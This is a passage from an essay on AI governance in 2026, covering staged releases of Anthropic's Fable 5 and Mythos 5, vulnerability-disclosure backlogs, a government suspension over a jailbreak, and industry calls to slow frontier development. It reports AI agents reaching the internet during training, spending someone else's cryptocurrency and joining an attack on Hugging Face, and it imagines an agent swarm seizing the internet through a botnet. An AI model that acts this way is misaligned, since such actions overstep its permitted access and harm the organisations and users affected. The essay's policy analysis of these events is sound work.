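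Willison (2026) reports that on 9 June Anthropic released two models of the same class, Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5 to the public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* explains that both run on one underlying model. The public therefore got a filtered version of this capability nine weeks after defenders got access, well short of the six to seven months that Epoch AI estimates open developers would need. Attackers who could not get past the filters had to wait longer.

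Some large partners used the time well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version. The volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software had a harder time, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

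Anthropic's public count covers only this open-source part. By 22 May, 18 days before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 repairs (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and counted 629 repairs (Anthropic, 2026).

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives a bleaker account. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in early September. Another 4,866 were with maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

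The two totals for repairs come from the same records. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's register, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger figure better measures what defenders achieved, although it doesn't show how many users have installed the repairs. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft repaired in their own products.

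Even on the larger figure, repair is far behind discovery. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers repaired about 100. On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known repair. At 100 a month, maintainers would need almost four years to repair them all, and a head start of six and a half months would let them repair about one in seven.

The backlog probably overstates the danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, and some of them will be false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no security flaw and six more described flaws of low severity. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. That may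 be so, but the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws that mattered before attackers learned of them.

Glasswing gave the largest software companies a useful head start and open-source maintainers a smaller one. Maintainers had too few people to check and repair the flaws, so extra staff would have helped them more than a longer delay before the public release.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6

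The US government imposed the next delay. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, it barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic obeyed but disagreed. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company called the jailbreak potentially narrow and said it did not defeat every safeguard.

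*Fables return and fallout* reports that officials let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic added safeguards against the problem. Fable 5 was back on 1 July. During the 19 days, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the requests in question, but it also refuses harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

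Unlike many delays, this one fixed a specific fault. It worked because someone had already found the fault and the models ran on Anthropic's own servers. It made little sense as a way to give defenders a head start, because for the first two weeks defenders lost access to the two models along with everyone else.

At the government's request, OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". The restriction temporarily kept the model from most people who might misuse it. It did not affect what the model did inside OpenAI, where a model from the same family spent someone else's cryptocurrency in late June and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack in July.

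A more regular system is taking shape. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days may be enough to find a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5, and the wait is shorter than either open-weight lag, so open models would be unlikely to cancel its benefit. But the review depends on a planned release, so it would not have covered the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

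### Slowing releases or slowing development

A rule that slows only releases leaves companies free to keep training. If a company finishes a new model every three months and releases each one three months later, the public is one model behind. If the delay grows to a year while training continues, the public is four models behind. At METR's current rate, the best model inside the company then has a time horizon ten times as long as the best one outside. Misuse comes later, but the most capable models spend longer where few people can examine them. Society also has less experience with anything like the company's latest work when each release comes.

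Slowing development postpones the dangers of training and internal use as well. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. Martin quotes its view that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Anthropic has a milder measure for internal use, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research. This would give staff some time to catch a fault before the model helped build its successor, but it would start too late for a case like OpenAI's, where agents first reached the internet during training.

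A slowdown in development also has a time limit. If only the leading closed companies stopped for a year, open developers three months behind might overtake them and would then publish the stronger weights without delay. Overtaking them would probably take longer than three months if open developers, like the follower in Gan's model, get much of their progress from the leader's discoveries. The slowdown would still have to include open developers eventually, because the closed companies can monitor the danger from their own models but not the danger from published weights.

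The weaker rule is easier to enforce. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but training happens in private, so a company that promised to slow down could continue unnoticed unless inspectors had access to its computers and records. Kokotajlo's reporting rules would help with this too, because outsiders would know what the best internal models could do and would notice if those models kept improving.

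## Whether warnings have led to a change of course

Gradual deployment makes AI safer only if people act on what it reveals. Until 2026, predictions about whether they would were guesses based on how people had responded to other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear weapons. Then AI agents broke into several organisations within a few months, and companies and governments had to decide what to do.

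### Do people heed warnings?

Optimists expect visible failures to frighten people into acting. Few legislators respond to arguments about future AI, but a break-in by an AI agent gives them a specific event to hold hearings on.

Pessimists fear that gradual deployment makes people complacent. After thirty uneventful releases, people expect the thirty-first to be uneventful too. That is sound reasoning if the danger resembles the bent coin, but a serious mistake if it resembles the mine, where each safe step makes the next one more dangerous. Near misses may not correct this expectation, because they do little damage and anyone who wants to carry on can call them minor bugs that engineers have already fixed.

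Soares took the pessimistic side in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). A warning shot is a failure that does limited harm and points to a much worse one. In early 2021, Soares had urged people in the effective altruism movement to treat COVID-19 as a rehearsal for AI. He didn't expect governments to coordinate on AI if a pandemic that killed tens of millions did not lead them to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. By his account, only a handful of researchers wanted that research, whereas enormous economic forces favour AI. Late in 2022, he judged that the effort had achieved approximately nothing.

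Kokotajlo replied that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, so the pandemic was not overwhelming evidence. A reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum listed successes, including fixing the Y2K computer bug and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. This reader thought the response depends partly on how suddenly the harm arrives, whether it threatens decision-makers personally and whether they have options ready. Another commenter recalled research suggesting that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", which bodes badly for AI.

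Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, hoped a warning would change what AI companies did, and had never expected warnings to work mainly through governments. Thomas Larsen agreed. He gave an 80 percent chance that, if a warning came, developers would become more cautious and move resources into alignment. He expected OpenAI to shift most of its resources there.

Eli Lifland estimated the chance that warnings would make the difference between catastrophe and a good future, if catastrophe would otherwise happen:

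0.75 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.7 percent

The four factors are the chances that a warning occurs, that people worried about AI have a good plan for it, that they have enough influence to carry out the plan, and that the plan is enough. Lifland considered the result fairly high for a single route to safety. Larsen thought a warning had less than a 10 percent chance of happening, but events in 2026 support Lifland's view on that point.

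*Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out eight conditions for a warning to succeed. It must happen, and early enough to leave time for a response. It must be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and a workable policy must be ready. If each condition had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 17 percent of the time.

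Backlash may be the hardest condition to meet, because after a cyberattack by AI agents, many people will want more AI for cyberdefence. Suddenness is also hard to meet, because people can get used to a slow series of small attacks. Preparation matters too. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a warning persuades mainly those who have already worked out what it would mean, and that earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what they were seeing. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, almost nobody is planning for one.

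The attack on Hugging Face met several of these conditions. It was surprising, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. But it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and no policy was ready to be adopted in response.

### The calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic said it favoured a pause only if several well-resourced companies in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026).

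In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines. They feared that AI research done by AI could speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results, and said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown across the whole frontier.

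The signatories were therefore asking for the ability to slow down, not yet for a slowdown. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow the race for people to survive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He urged every leading developer to act as if the attack had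 happened to them, rather than treat it as one company's failure.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its own staff's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies could keep training models, but he wanted them to take enough time to align and safeguard the models and to let outsiders confirm that they had done so.

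*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Business Standard reports that he promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In July he had proposed an industry-wide body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

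### Responses in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the idea two days later. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'* reports that he thought a slowdown would help China, that the government already had great power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

The Chinese foreign ministry was also hostile, but it was reacting to Amodei's call for continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China. A ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The ministry also said all parties should work together on AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Neither reply, as quoted, addressed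 whether AI development should slow down.

China's position matters because Amodei wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. But he also accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open model is about three months behind the best public closed models. American companies' unreleased models are further ahead, but probably not by a year or two. The rest of the delay would require an agreement with China or chip restrictions that widen the lead, and Amodei's call for those restrictions angered Beijing.

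The White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small joint step that Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

Trump also softened his position somewhat. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no legal force, though IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a passage that leaves open the option of making it law. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and none of its layers limits the speed of development.

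Amodei returned to speed in November with five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test the models and submit to audits.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators with access like that of employees.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people directing it.
5. The frontier as a whole must advance at a deliberate pace.

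He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

### What has actually changed

Most of the changes made by December let people see AI development more clearly. Those that slowed it were brief or covered only part of a company's work.

| Change in 2026 | Effect on the speed of development |
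|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release (summer) | Two-week pause |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI delayed Astra, its next model | Release a few weeks late |
| Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Part of training stopped for several weeks |
| Outside evaluators began work inside Anthropic (autumn) | None directly |
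| Six executives signed the White House accord (29 September) | None directly |
| Anthropic adopted a waiting period before a new model does capability research (November) | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier |

OpenAI's slowdown in August is the best evidence that a warning can change a company's course. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. In its Preparedness Framework, it had promised to slow development at that point until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

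The new safeguards have raised costs and interrupted work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. If the system raises its most serious alarm, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused on 18 August because they did not yet meet the new security standard.

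This happened almost a month before Amodei's essay, partly because of a rule OpenAI had first published in 2023. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but that the attack had made them more urgent. The episode suggests that a company is more likely to act on a warning if it has decided in advance what it will do. But a company can also change its rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework now that its models are reaching the thresholds, and that the new version will reflect what future models can do. This could make the rules stricter or looser.

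The delay was also short. The two-week pause lasted about an eighth of the time METR finds it takes for time horizons to double. OpenAI released Astra before Amodei's essay appeared, so no more than about five weeks passed between OpenAI's warning about the model and its release. OpenAI did restrict the most advanced hacking features to a small group of partners that protect critical infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Larsen was right that a warning would make OpenAI more cautious, but the company has not announced anything close to moving most of its resources into alignment.

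The September promises have had less visible effect on the pace. Shortly after the endorsements, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company had named a future model it would delay for the sake of pacing. Nor had anyone said whether slowing down meant an extra week of tests or six months between major models. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the gap between versions shrank after the call to slow down. METR still found very rapid progress in November. There is little sign of a slowdown so far, but one may still come, since a cut in research can take months to show up in releases.

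Governments have done more to inspect AI than to slow it. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials test models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January, requires published safety frameworks and incident reports (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

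Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July in response to the Hugging Face attack, according to Representative Ted Lieu's office. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules. In November, Amodei was still offering only an early outline of the federal law he wants.

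### Why slow down now and not in 2023?

Amodei did not support slowing down when others proposed it in 2023. He still thinks it made little sense then, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models at that point could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in serious ways, so he sees them as an almost endless source of evidence about how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

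If he is right, thesis A is false, because a model that can't carry out a cyberattack or sustain a plan is less likely to cause a catastrophe than one that can. His argument also counts against thesis B, since it implies a month of delay achieves much more at some times than at others. Suppose, for illustration, that a month of safety research removed 0.2 percent of the remaining danger in 2023 and removes 4 percent today. Eighteen extra months would have cut the danger by about 4 percent in 2023 and would cut it by about half today.

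The argument also partly supports gradual deployment. Researchers have useful evidence because developers built a series of models and watched them fail while the damage was still small. But much of the evidence that changed Amodei's mind came from training and testing inside companies. That evidence supports building AI in steps and studying each model carefully. It is less useful for judging whether the public needs to use every model.

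In 2022 and 2023, Christiano and Soares already thought that researchers could learn a lot from weak models. Even if Amodei is right about the past, his reasoning is risky as a general rule. Next year's models will probably be more informative than this year's, so a developer could always use the same argument to put off slowing down. At some point the models become too dangerous to learn from, and Amodei thinks that point may be less than a year away.

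### Self-interest, weak measures and antitrust law

Some critics think the companies mainly want to protect themselves. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor established companies over newcomers. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he added that AI companies' motives for caution aren't purely altruistic, because they face huge legal claims if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Vice President JD Vance said the requests for regulation seemed a bit like a Trojan horse.

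Anthropic had faced similar suspicion in June, when the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not consider the company's talk of a pause a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

Dave Karpf makes a more detailed case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes Amodei is sincere, but says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

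Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but governments require banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects AI evaluators without that government backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He thinks many will apply for jobs at the company if they earn far less than the staff they check.

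These are good reasons to want evaluators a company can't fire, but weaker reasons to dismiss the warnings, since a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary. OpenAI lost time and money by pausing, so the pause is harder to explain as advertising.

Others object that the proposals are too weak. Sanders called the executives' agreement a start, but wants superintelligence banned as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an immediate halt to advances in general AI capability. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards far too low and objects to its racing to lead the field, especially since Amodei admits that the company could set an example from second place. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

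Antitrust law is an obstacle to his second step. Courts may treat an agreement among competitors to hold back products as a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Six days after the endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

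The law is much less of an obstacle to a company that slows down by itself, as OpenAI briefly did in August. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. The companies answer that one acting alone would fall behind its rivals, which is why the July signatories asked for tools to slow everyone at once.
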